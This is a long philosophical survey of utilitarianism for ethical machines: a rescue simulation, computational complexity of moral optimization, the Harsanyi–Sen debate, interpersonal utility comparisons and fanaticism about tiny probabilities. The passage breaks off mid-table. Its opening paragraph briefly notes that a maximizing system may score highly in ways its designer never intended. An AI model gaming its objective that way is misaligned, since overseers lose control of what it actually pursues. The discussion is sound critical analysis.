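Roff describes a danger of maximizing in general. A maximizer gives no weight to anything its objective leaves out, and it may find ways to score highly that the designer never thought of. This is just as true if the objective penalizes broken promises or disobeyed rules. Roff's practical suggestion to restrict which actions a system may take does not depend on the comparison with pleasure either, and neither does her observation that designing a reward is a moral choice, even when the designer thinks of it as engineering.

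### One theory and several rescue plans

Programmers who agree on utilitarianism still have to make choices that the theory does not settle. Peterson (2023), in *Further Thoughts on Defining f(x) for Ethical Machines*, used computer simulations to argue that these choices leave room for reasonable disagreement about what a machine should do. *Understanding the Limits of Explainable Ethical AI* includes this work, and later simulations extended it.

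The simulations concern a rescue centre with one available vehicle and two accidents. At the smaller accident, the vehicle is certain to save one person. At the larger one, it has an even chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The larger accident has the higher expected number of lives saved, 1.5 against 1. But a cautious programmer might also want to know how likely the centre is to save fewer lives by always choosing the larger accident. The program simulates a series of such choices 10,000 times and counts how often this happens. Always choosing the larger accident passes the test if it does worse in fewer than 0.5% of the series. For the even chance, one can also work out the exact probabilities:

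| Choices in the series | Chance of saving fewer lives at the larger accidents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 18.75% |
| 100 | About 0.04% |

So the answer depends on whether the programmer means one dispatcher facing the choice once or many centres facing it for years. It also depends on how the program represents ignorance of the chance of a successful rescue. The program might draw that chance at random between 0 and 1. If it draws again for every accident, the results match those for an even chance. If it draws once for the whole series, always choosing the larger accident does worse about a third of the time, however long the series is, because about a third of the draws give a chance below one third.

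These reversals come from the 0.5% test, which is not part of utilitarianism. The average chance of success is one half in both versions, so a program that simply maximized the expected number of lives saved would always choose the larger accident. The two versions also suit different situations, since drawing once makes sense if all the rescues share some unknown difficulty, and drawing afresh makes sense if they don't.

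A result that is harder to dismiss arises when the program represents an unknown chance of success as a random range and then draws a value from that range. If it picks the bottom of the range first, anywhere from 0 to 1, and then the top from the space that is left, the average chance of success is 0.625. If it picks the top first, the average is 0.375. With two people in the larger accident, the expected number of lives saved there is 1.25 in the first case, so the vehicle goes there, and 0.75 in the second, so it goes to the smaller accident. The programmer may not have realized that the order of two lines of code could change where the vehicle goes.

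A careful programmer would check the average and correct it, so the example is no objection to utilitarianism itself. But it shows that the theory yields a verdict only once someone has supplied the probabilities. Tardif, Beaudoin and Peterson (2026) accordingly argue in *Explaining Why Instrumental Rationality is Insufficient for Ethical Behavior* that a machine built to maximize expected utility also needs standards for what it believes.

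### A billion combinations of thirty actions

Even if the values and probabilities are all settled, the machine still has to find the best option. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) studies this problem using computational complexity theory, which measures how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. A problem is tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the problem. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon becomes unmanageable.

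If a machine has to choose one of n actions and is given the value of each, it can check them all in about n steps. But machines can usually take several actions, and the value of taking them together may differ from the sum of their separate values. A new clinic may be useless without a bus route to it, and the bus route useless without the clinic. With n possible actions there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, not counting the option of doing nothing. Thirty actions give 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years to check at one per second. A computer that checked a billion per second would need 13 days for fifty actions and about 37 years for sixty. (Stenseke's figure of 37 billion years for sixty is a slip.) If the order of the actions matters too, the number of possibilities grows even faster. Four actions allow 15 combinations but 64 ordered plans.

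The machine can't avoid this search if the combinations' values follow no pattern and it can learn each value only by checking it, because any combination it skipped might have been the best. But there is usually some pattern. If the measures' values simply add up, the machine can find the best plan in thirty steps by choosing every measure with a positive value. If it may take at most two measures, there are only 465 plans to check. If it may take any number of measures but only pairs of them interact, the values of those 465 plans determine the value of every other plan, but finding the best one is still NP-hard.

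The term "NP-hard" relies on two classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, such as whether some route visits every town within a given distance. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Stenseke assumes, as nearly all computer scientists do, that P and NP are different. If they are, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly.

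### Planning, prediction and hidden information

So far, the machine has been told what each plan would lead to. Without that help, it has to work out the consequences itself, which brings further difficulties.

Planning is hard partly because plans can be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The rules are simple, but a stack of thirty discs takes more than a billion moves. Many planning problems are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

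A machine might predict the effects of its actions with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a probability that depends on its direct causes. Stenseke draws one for a runaway trolley. Public holidays affect how many operators are working, staffing and rain affect how stressed they are, and so on until the trolley hits one group of people or another. That network has eight yes-or-no variables, so there are only 256 combinations. In large networks, calculating the exact probability of an event is NP-hard, and so is approximating it to within a guaranteed margin.

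Some networks are much easier. If the events form a single chain, each causing the next, the work grows only in proportion to the length of the chain. There is also a fast way to approximate the probabilities if no conditional probability in the network is extreme, but a machine meant to prevent rare disasters has to deal with extreme probabilities.

Machines also have to act without seeing everything that matters. For example, a care robot might be unable to observe a patient's pain directly and instead hear either a groan or silence each minute. The best response may depend on everything it has heard so far, and after thirty minutes there are about a billion possible sequences. If the task lasts a fixed number of steps, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete. If the task has no end, the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

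| Problem | Result | Further assumption needed to rule out a fast general method |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination, when the values follow no pattern | All 2ⁿ − 1 combinations need checking | None |
| Best combination, when only pairs interact | NP-hard | P differs from NP |
| Probabilities in a Bayesian network, exact or approximate | NP-hard | P differs from NP |
| Many planning problems | PSPACE-complete | P differs from PSPACE |
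| Hidden information, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | P differs from PSPACE |
| Hidden information, no end | Undecidable | None |

Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, so if P differs from NP, it differs from PSPACE as well.

All of these are worst-case results. They rule out a method that quickly solves every problem of a given kind, but the problems a particular machine meets may be small or structured in a way that makes them easy. Stenseke acknowledges this and still concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is right if a perfect machine would have to find the best act in every possible situation, but a dispatch program with two vehicles and five accidents may still be able to find the best plan.

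### How good an approximation can be

A machine that cannot find the best plan may be able to find one that is nearly as good. For some problems, there are algorithms that guarantee a certain fraction of the best possible result. Suppose a hospital has to divide its patients between two wards and wants to separate as many pairs who upset each other as it can. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a fast algorithm is guaranteed to separate at least about 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would.

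For a long time, nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could improve on that figure. Theorists had proved that guaranteeing more than about 94.1% is NP-hard, but they could prove the same for anything better than about 87.8% only by assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximately satisfy certain systems of constraints. In October 2026 OpenAI used AI to prove the conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*, so the 87.8% result now holds without that assumption. The proof sets similar limits for many other optimization problems.

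For some problems there is no useful guarantee. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten with fewer babysitters than children, where unwatched children may get up to mischief. In the general form of this problem, it is PSPACE-hard even to tell whether the best schedule would achieve anything. A fast algorithm that guaranteed any fixed fraction of the best result would answer that question, so providing such a guarantee is PSPACE-hard too.

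A guarantee of 87.8% may be good enough for the wards, but few people would be satisfied with a guarantee that a machine will save at least 88 of the 100 people it could save. As Stenseke notes, how large a shortfall is acceptable is a moral question, and the algorithm cannot settle it. In practice, though, an algorithm often does much better than its guarantee, which describes only the hardest cases.

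### Rules can be hard to follow too

Programmers might avoid these calculations by giving the machine rules. Stenseke cites Lindner and colleagues, who compared how hard it is to decide whether a plan is permissible under various moral principles. If the rules forbid certain acts, a program can check each step of the plan against a list of them, so the work grows in proportion to the plan's length. Under utilitarianism, the program has to compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. A principle of avoiding harm falls between the two in difficulty.

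The comparison favours rules partly because someone has already labelled the acts as permitted or forbidden. In real life, a machine has to recognize when a rule applies. "Do not harm others" is fairly clear for a self-driving car, which mostly has to avoid collisions. A robot in a classroom could hurt people in many ways, so to obey the same rule it would have to predict the effects of its actions, just as a utilitarian machine would. It could also obey the rule by doing nothing, but then it would be useless.

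Rules about specific acts can also be computationally hard to follow. Suppose a machine manages its owner's diary and has made many promises of the form "I will come on Monday, or send Ben, or pay for a taxi", where some of the options exclude others. Deciding whether it can keep every promise is a version of the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved to be as hard as any in NP. Stenseke (2023) found that learning from experience can also be intractable in the worst case, although his *How to build nice robots* (2025) favours an approach based on virtue ethics that relies on such learning.

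### A standard that nobody calculates

Utilitarians have a well-known reply to the objection that their theory demands impossible calculations, which is that the greatest happiness is a standard for judging acts and people need not work it out before every choice. Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick all held this view. Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, which sailors take to sea with the calculations already done. On this view, a machine can use rules and approximations, and utilitarianism explains what makes them good ones.

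The reply succeeds against the claim that the complexity results refute utilitarianism, because one of a billion plans may be the best even if nobody can find it. But a utilitarian who makes this reply can no longer argue that the theory suits machines because it is easy to compute. A car that stops at every red light may run the same code whether its programmer was a utilitarian or a Kantian.

Roff doubts that a utilitarian can keep the standard separate from the procedure. Sooner or later, breaking a rule will do more good than keeping it. A utilitarian who keeps it anyway seems to value the rule for its own sake, and one who breaks it is back to judging each act by its consequences.

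This overlooks how often the machine may be wrong about exceptions. Suppose breaking a rule would do more good in one case out of a thousand, and the machine recognizes every such case but also mistakes 1% of the ordinary cases for exceptions. In a thousand cases it will report about eleven exceptions, only one of them genuine. If it breaks the rule in all eleven, it will act wrongly about ten times by the utilitarian standard, but if it always keeps the rule, it will act wrongly only once. Unless the good in the genuine case is more than about ten times the average harm in the others, a utilitarian designer should make the machine keep the rule. She can do this without worshipping the rule, and should change her mind if the machine gets better at spotting exceptions.

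The designer still has to choose the rules, and finding the best set raises the same difficulty. A rulebook that specifies one of two responses in each of thirty situations has about a billion possible versions. But she can improve the rules without finding the best set, by testing two dispatch rules on records of past accidents and keeping the one that would have saved more people. This works well for deaths within a day of an accident, but much less well for effects that spread over decades. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with time, as Card and Smith point out, and there may be no record that shows which rule did better.

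## What utility numbers measure and whether they compare between people

A program that counts the lives it saves can count each life as one, but well-being has no obvious unit. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem might supply one, because it leads to a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities, which are derived from people's preferences between gambles. Defenders and critics of the theorem disagree about whether this sum is a sum of well-being. Those who think it is must still explain how to compare one person's utilities with another's.

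### When the two scales differ

Suppose that Ann's and Ben's VNM utilities are the square roots of their well-being, and that a government must choose between two outcomes.

| Outcome | Well-being of Ann and Ben | Total well-being | VNM utilities | Total VNM utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 49 and 49 | 98 | 7 and 7 | 14 |
| Uneven | 100 and 4 | 104 | 10 and 2 | 12 |

A utilitarian prefers the uneven outcome because it contains more well-being, while someone who follows Harsanyi's theorem and gives Ann and Ben equal weight prefers the even one. This second person adds up numbers called utilities, but her view is prioritarian about well-being.

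Sen made this objection in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) with an imaginary conversation. Someone compares two states of society, x and y, each with two people. She puts their welfare at 5 and 2 in x, and at 10 and 0 in y. The total is higher in y, but she recommends x. She also satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and her VNM values for the same four positions are 7 and 4 in x, and 10 and 0 in y, which gives x the higher total, 11 against 10. She explains that the welfare numbers are her own view of how well off each person is, whereas the VNM values also reflect her attitude to distribution. Sen concluded that whether to be a utilitarian is a moral question, which nobody can settle by defining utilities so that "the only operation they are good for is addition".

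Harsanyi replied that anyone who chooses policies by adding VNM utilities is a utilitarian, and that refusing to call those utilities welfare only disguises the fact. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, Weymark (1991) sided with Sen. Arrow had pointed out that people's preferences don't require anyone to use the VNM scale, so Weymark saw no ethical significance in Harsanyi's formula being a plain sum on that scale. Weymark (2005) later conceded, in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but he still found no compelling moral reason to measure well-being by it.

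Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism, but they think it shows that anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises and treats people impartially must be exactly as averse to inequality between people as it is right to be to risk within one life. If utility is the square root of the amount a person gets, for example, an even chance of 100 or 4 is only as good for Ann as a certain 36, although the average is 52. Adding up the same square roots across people also ranks an equal split above an unequal one with the same total.

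Getting from there to utilitarianism also requires what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives her more expected well-being. Broome finds this implausible at first sight, since it makes a certain 50 units of well-being no better for Ann than a coin toss between 100 and nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality imply that everyone's good must involve the same attitude to risk, and neutrality stands out because it favours neither caution nor risk-taking. That would be a good reason to choose neutrality as a convention, but it is a weaker reason to believe that the coin toss is as good for Ann as the certain 50.

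### Whether well-being had a scale to begin with

Sen's objection requires that Ann's gain from 49 to 100 have a definite size, independent of which gambles she would or should accept. Greaves doubts this. She imagines people moving cubic boxes through doorways of different widths. They all know which of two boxes is bigger, but whether a box "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide has no answer until they decide what the phrase means. The doorway must be twice as wide if they mean twice the side length, but only about 26% wider if they mean twice the volume.

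She thinks "well-being" was similarly indefinite before the 1940s. People agreed, for instance, that a hundred dollars improves a poor person's life more than a comfortable person's, but their use of the word didn't determine exactly how much more. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning, as physicists did when, because of relativity, they had to distinguish two quantities that Newton's followers had both called mass. He didn't confuse two quantities or change the subject. On his definition, Ann's levels in the table are 7 and 10, and the even outcome contains more well-being.

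A critic can answer Greaves by producing another scale. Greaves, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, discuss several candidates:

| Method | How it measures a gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs between people | By how many people would have to receive it to match one person's larger gain | Assumes that benefits to different people add up |
| Trade-offs over time | By how many years in one state are worth a year in another | Assumes that an extra year is worth as much in a long life as in a short one |
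| Trade-offs between goods | By how much of one good, such as pleasure, would be worth as much | Assumes that achievement, say, adds the same amount to a happy life as to a miserable one |
| Noticeable steps | By the number of just-noticeable increases in pleasure | Two steps may be equally noticeable without mattering equally |
| Physiology | By the change in a hormone or in how fast certain neurons fire | The same bodily change may matter more in some circumstances than in others |
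| Comparing exchanges | By whether swapping one outcome for another is better than some other swap | Relies on direct judgments about which improvement is larger |

Greaves tentatively concludes that the VNM scale has an advantage over the physical ones, because it comes from judgments about which risks are worth taking and so has some connection with how much a gain matters. The last method in the table is the strongest challenge to this conclusion. If people can judge directly that one improvement is larger than another, as the speaker in Sen's conversation does, they have a scale that does not depend on gambles.

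Greaves's reply also makes utilitarianism less distinctive. Once gambles define the scale, a "utilitarian" may prefer the even outcome for the same reasons as a prioritarian, and the dispute about inequality becomes a dispute about how cautious people should be in their own lives. The quarrel with Sen, which Greaves calls a matter of words, is substantive for someone who believes, with Bentham, that pleasure comes in amounts and that there should be as much of it as possible. That person would choose the uneven outcome however "well-being" was defined.

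A critic of Harsanyi therefore has to describe a way of measuring gains that doesn't rely on gambles and explain why moral importance follows that measure. A defender has to show that no such measure exists or that it agrees with the VNM scale.

### A utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to show that VNM utility agrees with Sen's scale of well-being. They grant that this scale is independent of VNM utility, and imagine a classical utilitarian who already uses it to rank riskless outcomes by total well-being. They then assume that she can extend her ranking to gambles without violating the axioms of expected utility theory or ex ante Pareto. On these assumptions, each person's VNM utility must be a straight-line function of their well-being.

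Otherwise, independence and ex ante Pareto can conflict, as the square-root example shows. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann gets 100 and Ben 4, or the reverse. Either result totals 104, so the utilitarian prefers it to giving each person 49, which totals 98. By independence, she must also prefer the toss. But the toss gives each person an expected utility of (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6, while a certain 49 gives each of them 7, so ex ante Pareto requires her to prefer the certain outcome.

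The general proof uses Harsanyi's theorem. The utilitarian satisfies its premises, so her ranking must follow both total well-being and a weighted sum of VNM utilities. Moving one unit of well-being from Ann to Ben leaves the total unchanged, so it must leave the weighted sum unchanged too. Ben's weighted gain in utility must therefore equal Ann's weighted loss, however well off either is. This requires each unit of well-being to add the same amount of utility as the one before. So anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises, utilitarian or not, must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being, though the weights may be unequal.

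Critics can question the assumption that the utilitarian's ranking extends to gambles in this way. Given Fleurbaey and Mongin's other assumptions, it does so only if the scales match, and Sen doubted that they do. If VNM utilities are square roots, a classical utilitarian has to violate one of Harsanyi's premises, while a prioritarian can keep them all. The proof therefore challenges utilitarians who think the scales differ, but not people who were never utilitarians. Greaves objects instead that there is no independent scale, so the symbols Fleurbaey and Mongin use for it don't refer to anything.

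Another worry is that the theorem takes probabilities as given. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that neither of Harsanyi's theorems extends well to the framework economists usually prefer, in which people form their own probabilities. Suppose Ann and Ben bet their savings on opposite sides of an election, each 90% sure of winning. Each thinks the bet improves their prospects, but their agreement is a poor reason to call it better overall, since they can't both be right about the odds.

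### Ann's units and Ben's units

Even if VNM utility measures each person's well-being perfectly, the theorem doesn't determine how much a unit of Ann's is worth in units of Ben's. Suppose they have these utilities for three options:

| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum | Ann, rescaled | Ben, rescaled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
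| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Option A has the highest total if we add the original numbers, but B does if we first rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. If one of Ben's units is worth k of Ann's, A scores 10, B scores 6 + 3k and C scores 4k. A wins if k is below 4/3, B if k is between 4/3 and 6, and C if k is above 6.

Bentham himself saw the difficulty of adding one person's happiness to another's. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) quotes him as writing that one person's happiness will never be another's, and that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears." In 1932, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that introspection tells nobody what is going on in someone else's mind, so there is no way to compare two people's satisfactions.

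List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, separates three kinds of comparison, and different moral rules need different ones. A utilitarian choosing for a fixed group has to compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, but doesn't need to know who is better off. Adding 100 to all of Ben's utility numbers, for example, raises every option's total by 100 and doesn't change how the options rank. Applying Rawls's difference principle requires knowing who is worst off, but not how much anyone gains. If the number of people can vary, a utilitarian also needs a zero that means the same for everyone, because adding a person raises the total only if that person's utility is above zero.

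Harsanyi thought that people make these comparisons whether they admit it or not. Just as a rational gambler acts as if she had assigned probabilities, someone who satisfies his premises acts as if she had compared people's gains. If she chooses B, for example, she treats Ben's unit as worth between 4/3 and 6 of Ann's. This is true, but it doesn't help someone who has not yet chosen. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he held that the weights could be objective if we knew enough about the people concerned, and otherwise depended on value judgments.

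### Where an exchange rate could come from

One proposal, the zero–one rule, puts everyone on the same scale by setting each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, this rule is the only way to compare people's well-being. He thought the rule unfair, and took this as a reason to reject that account of well-being. Weintraub replies in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman fails to show that the rule is the only way.

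The rule gives people with extreme preferences less influence over ordinary options. Suppose somebody adds a fourth option, D, which nobody would choose. It is worth 0 to Ben and would be a catastrophe for Ann, at −90. Ann's scale now runs from −90 to 10, so A, B and C get 1, 0.96 and 0.9 for her, while Ben's numbers stay the same. The sums become 1, 1.71 and 1.9, and C wins because adding D has squeezed Ann's scores for the other options close together. Using every conceivable outcome instead of the current options would stop the scale from changing, but anyone who can imagine something terrible would then have very little say in everyday matters. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a summary of Hausman's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that if there is no limit to how good or bad outcomes can be for someone, she has no top or bottom to set at 1 or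 0.

Fixing each person's utility scale by two ordinary conditions gives more weight to the other desires of people who care little about the difference between those conditions. Suppose being hungry counts as 0 for everybody and being well fed as 1. An ascetic who hardly cares about food but longs to visit a shrine might rate the visit 50 units above staying at home. On this scale, her pilgrimage outweighs feeding 49 hungry people.

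Another proposal uses extended preferences, which are preferences for being one person in one situation rather than another person in another. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think such preferences make sense. A preference for being Ann with option A over being Ben with option C already compares two people. But extended preferences differ from person to person. Harsanyi expected them to agree once the description of each life included everything that had shaped the person's tastes. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, rejected this argument on the grounds that Harsanyi had confused the causes of a preference with its objects. In his example, Olga values scholarship and Neil values money. Olga may prefer being a scholar who loves scholarship to being a banker who loves banking, even after learning what made each of them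 that way.

Combining preferences that differ can lead to a contradiction. Greaves and Lederman prove this in general, and Olga and Neil can illustrate it. Suppose everyone agrees that Neil would have a better life as a scholar than Olga would, perhaps because a better university would hire him, and that Olga would have a better life as a banker than Neil would. Suppose also that each person's own preferences determine which career is better for that person. Then:

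1. Being Olga the scholar is better than being Olga the banker, because Olga prefers it.
2. Being Olga the banker is better than being Neil the banker, because everyone agrees.
3. Being Neil the banker is better than being Neil the scholar, because Neil prefers it.
4. Being Neil the scholar is better than being Olga the scholar, because everyone agrees.

The ranking is circular. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance could prevent this by requiring everyone to defer to Olga about Olga's life and to Neil about Neil's. But Greaves and Lederman find no good argument that rational people must defer in this way. For example, Olga may think so little of banking that she would rather be a scholar even if she had Neil's tastes.

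Imagining oneself in other people's places can correct mistakes about what Ben's life is like, but it doesn't tell an observer how many of Ann's units one of Ben's is worth. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik argued in 1968 that an observer can experience Ann's situation only by becoming Ann in imagination, and so must value it as she does. Greaves and Lederman answer that two people can imagine exactly the same life and react to it differently.

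A hedonist could try to measure feeling directly. The economist William Stanley Jevons, whom Narens and Luce (1983) quote, saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. Brain scans may have made this less hopeless than it was in Jevons's day, but they measure blood flow or electrical activity, and researchers still have to assume that equal activity means equal pleasure in different brains. Counting just-noticeable steps requires a similar assumption, and the method favours people who notice smaller differences. If Ann notices twice as many steps as Ben between a cold room and a warm one, she counts as gaining twice as much from a heater.

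Broome concludes that comparisons are impossible if preferences are the only evidence about well-being. He thinks people plainly can compare, so he rejects the view that preferences are the only evidence. List agrees that the evidence can't fix the exchange rate, but compares the problem to translation. According to the philosopher W. V. Quine, incompatible translations of a language can fit everything its speakers say and do, yet people translate successfully because they share conventions. List thinks people can similarly settle on an exchange rate by giving moral significance to certain conditions, such as hunger, or by assuming a fixed link between well-being and something observable. As the ascetic's pilgrimage shows, the exchange rate may depend heavily on which conditions they choose.

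### What a program that adds utilities has to assume

Suppose a council asks residents to score several plans for a park from 0 to 10, and a program adds up the scores and recommends the plan with the highest total. If the council wants the plan that does residents the most good, it has to assume that they prefer what is good for them and that a step from 2 to 3 is as large a benefit as a step from 8 to 9. The council could instead derive the scores from residents' choices between gambles, but the total would then depend partly on how cautious the residents are.

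The program also needs a rule for weighing one resident's scores against another's. Adding the raw scores counts every point equally, so a resident who gives every plan 5 or 6 has a tenth of the influence of one who uses the whole range. Rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 is not neutral either, because it gives a resident who hardly cares which plan wins the same range as one who cares a lot.

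The designer may not need an exact rate. We can know that a mosquito net does a child in a malarial region more good than $5 does a well-off donor without measuring their feelings precisely. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models rough comparisons like this mathematically, leaving some pairs of situations unranked. A program could use the same idea by trying every exchange rate that the designer considers reasonable. If Ben's unit is worth between two and five of Ann's, B has the highest total at every rate in that range, and the program can recommend it. If the range is from one to five, the program can rule out C, but a person or some further rule has to choose between A and B.

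## Tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

Utilitarians would have trouble with very large values even if they knew exactly how to compare one person's gain with another's. Total well-being has no upper limit, so when a theory multiplies probability by value, an outcome with any probability above zero can outweigh everything that is likely to happen if its value is large enough.

### A gamble worth more than any of its prizes

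Daniel Bernoulli developed his theory of utility partly to deal with the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is 2 ducats if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected prize is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Someone who maximizes expected money should therefore give everything she owns for one ticket, although her chance of winning more than 1,000 ducats is only 1 in 512.

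Bernoulli answered that each additional ducat adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the gamble is worth no more than 4 ducats for certain. But the problem returns if the prizes grow fast enough. If the prize for tails on toss n is large enough to have a utility of 2ⁿ, the expected utility is infinite. Such prizes are always possible if utility has no upper limit.

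The gamble is then better than any prize it can pay, because every prize is finite. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how strange this is with two separate St Petersburg tickets. You know in advance that, whatever the first ticket pays, you would rather have the second. Yet before anyone tosses a coin, the two tickets are equally good. The paper also mentions the Petrograd gamble, which always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg gamble. It is plainly better, but its expected utility is infinite too.

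The version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem stated earlier avoids these puzzles because it covers a finite set of outcomes, one of which must be best. If utility has no limit and St Petersburg gambles are possible, an agent who maximizes expected utility prefers even the smallest chance of playing one to any finite prize, which violates the continuity axiom.

### A million lives or one chance in 10²⁰

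Bernoulli's answer is not available for lives, because a utilitarian holds that the last life saved matters as much as the first. Suppose you can save a million people for certain, or take a gamble with one chance in 10²⁰ of saving 10³⁰ people. (Only about eight billion people are alive now, but the 10³⁰ could include future people.) The expected number saved by the gamble is

10³⁰ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10¹⁰,

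or ten billion, which is ten thousand times as many as a million. So anyone who maximizes the expected number of lives saved must let the million die. The gamble is less likely to succeed than a coin is to land heads 66 times in a row. Someone who had taken it every second since the Big Bang would have had less than a 1% chance of winning even once.

Most people would save the million. But Beckstead and Thomas show that a general policy of refusing such gambles has a drawback. In their story, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers you ten years with probability 0.999 instead, which seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and each further trade again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

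| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades, you are almost certain to die that night. Yet each trade looked like an improvement, so by transitivity the last ticket is better than the first. A similar chain of about 46,000 steps leads from saving a million lives for certain to a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving some far larger number.

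One response is to accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and most philosophers now call fanaticism. Another, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, is to refuse some trade along the way. Someone who does this passes up a vastly greater benefit to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Anyone who rejects both responses must give up transitivity. If she also thinks the first ticket is better than the last, every ticket is worse than some other, which exposes her to a money pump.

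### A ceiling on utility

The tidiest way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility. For example, let the utility of n good lives be

u(n) = n/(n + 10⁹).

A million lives have a utility of about 0.001, and the utility of any number of lives stays below 1. The gamble on 10³⁰ lives therefore has an expected utility of about 10⁻²⁰, far less than that of saving the million. An agent with this utility function obeys all the axioms, and no gamble can have infinite expected utility for her.

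But very large additional benefits now add almost nothing to her utility. Saving a trillion people for certain has a utility of 0.999. A 99.8% chance of saving 10³⁰ people has an expected utility of 0.998, so she would rather save the trillion, even though the other option would very probably save a billion billion times as many.

The ceiling also makes the value of a rescue depend on people nobody can affect. Suppose n is the number of good lives there have ever been. In an otherwise empty universe, saving a million people adds about 0.001. If a trillion good lives already exist in distant galaxies, saving them adds about a millionth as much. The limit on the value of curing headaches has the same drawback.

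An agent whose utility function has a ceiling can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good records of a happy past but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked them. To put numbers on the example, suppose the past contained a trillion good lives if the records are genuine and no net good if they are fake, and the chance of fakery is 1 in 10,000. One policy saves a million people if the records are genuine. Another saves 100,000 people if they are fake. With the function above, the first adds about 10⁻⁹ to expected utility and the second about 10⁻⁸, so the agent chooses the second, even though it is almost certain to save nobody.

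### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Nicholas Smith has defended a version of this idea. He argues that people can't measure probabilities with unlimited precision, so a rule for choosing must allow a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* replies that the new threshold would need a margin of error too. Someone allowed to ignore probabilities below one in a million would then be allowed to ignore those below two in a million, and so on until she was allowed to ignore any probability.

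The simplest form of the rule also makes the verdict depend on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose you ignore any outcome with a probability below one in a million and enter a lottery with ten million tickets, each of which wins a slightly different holiday. Each holiday has a probability of one in ten million, so you ignore them all, although you are certain to win one. If you describe every prize as "a holiday", that outcome has a probability of 1. Barrington found the same weakness in absolute rules that ignore small risks.

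Beckstead and Thomas suggest fixing this by ranking the possible outcomes from worst to best, setting aside a small share of the probability (the threshold) at each end, and calculating the expected value of the rest, using the two ends only to break ties. Dividing the outcomes more finely then no longer changes the result, but the threshold matters far too much. A chance of saving 10⁸⁰ people that falls just short of the threshold is never better than a chance of saving one person that just exceeds it.

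Many real choices also involve small differences in probability rather than small probabilities. Suppose a project would cut the risk of human extinction from 2% to 1.9999999%. Both figures are well above any sensible threshold, so the repaired rule counts the difference in full. Someone who still prefers a sure benefit to this project needs a broader principle, that saving one more person for certain is better than any gain, however large, whose probability is small enough.

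In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2025), Tarsney argues that principles of this kind lead to circular preferences. A simplified example shows how. To keep the table short, it counts a probability of one third as "small enough". Each column is one of three equally likely situations, and each entry is the number of people saved.

| Plan | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
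| Q | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 3 |

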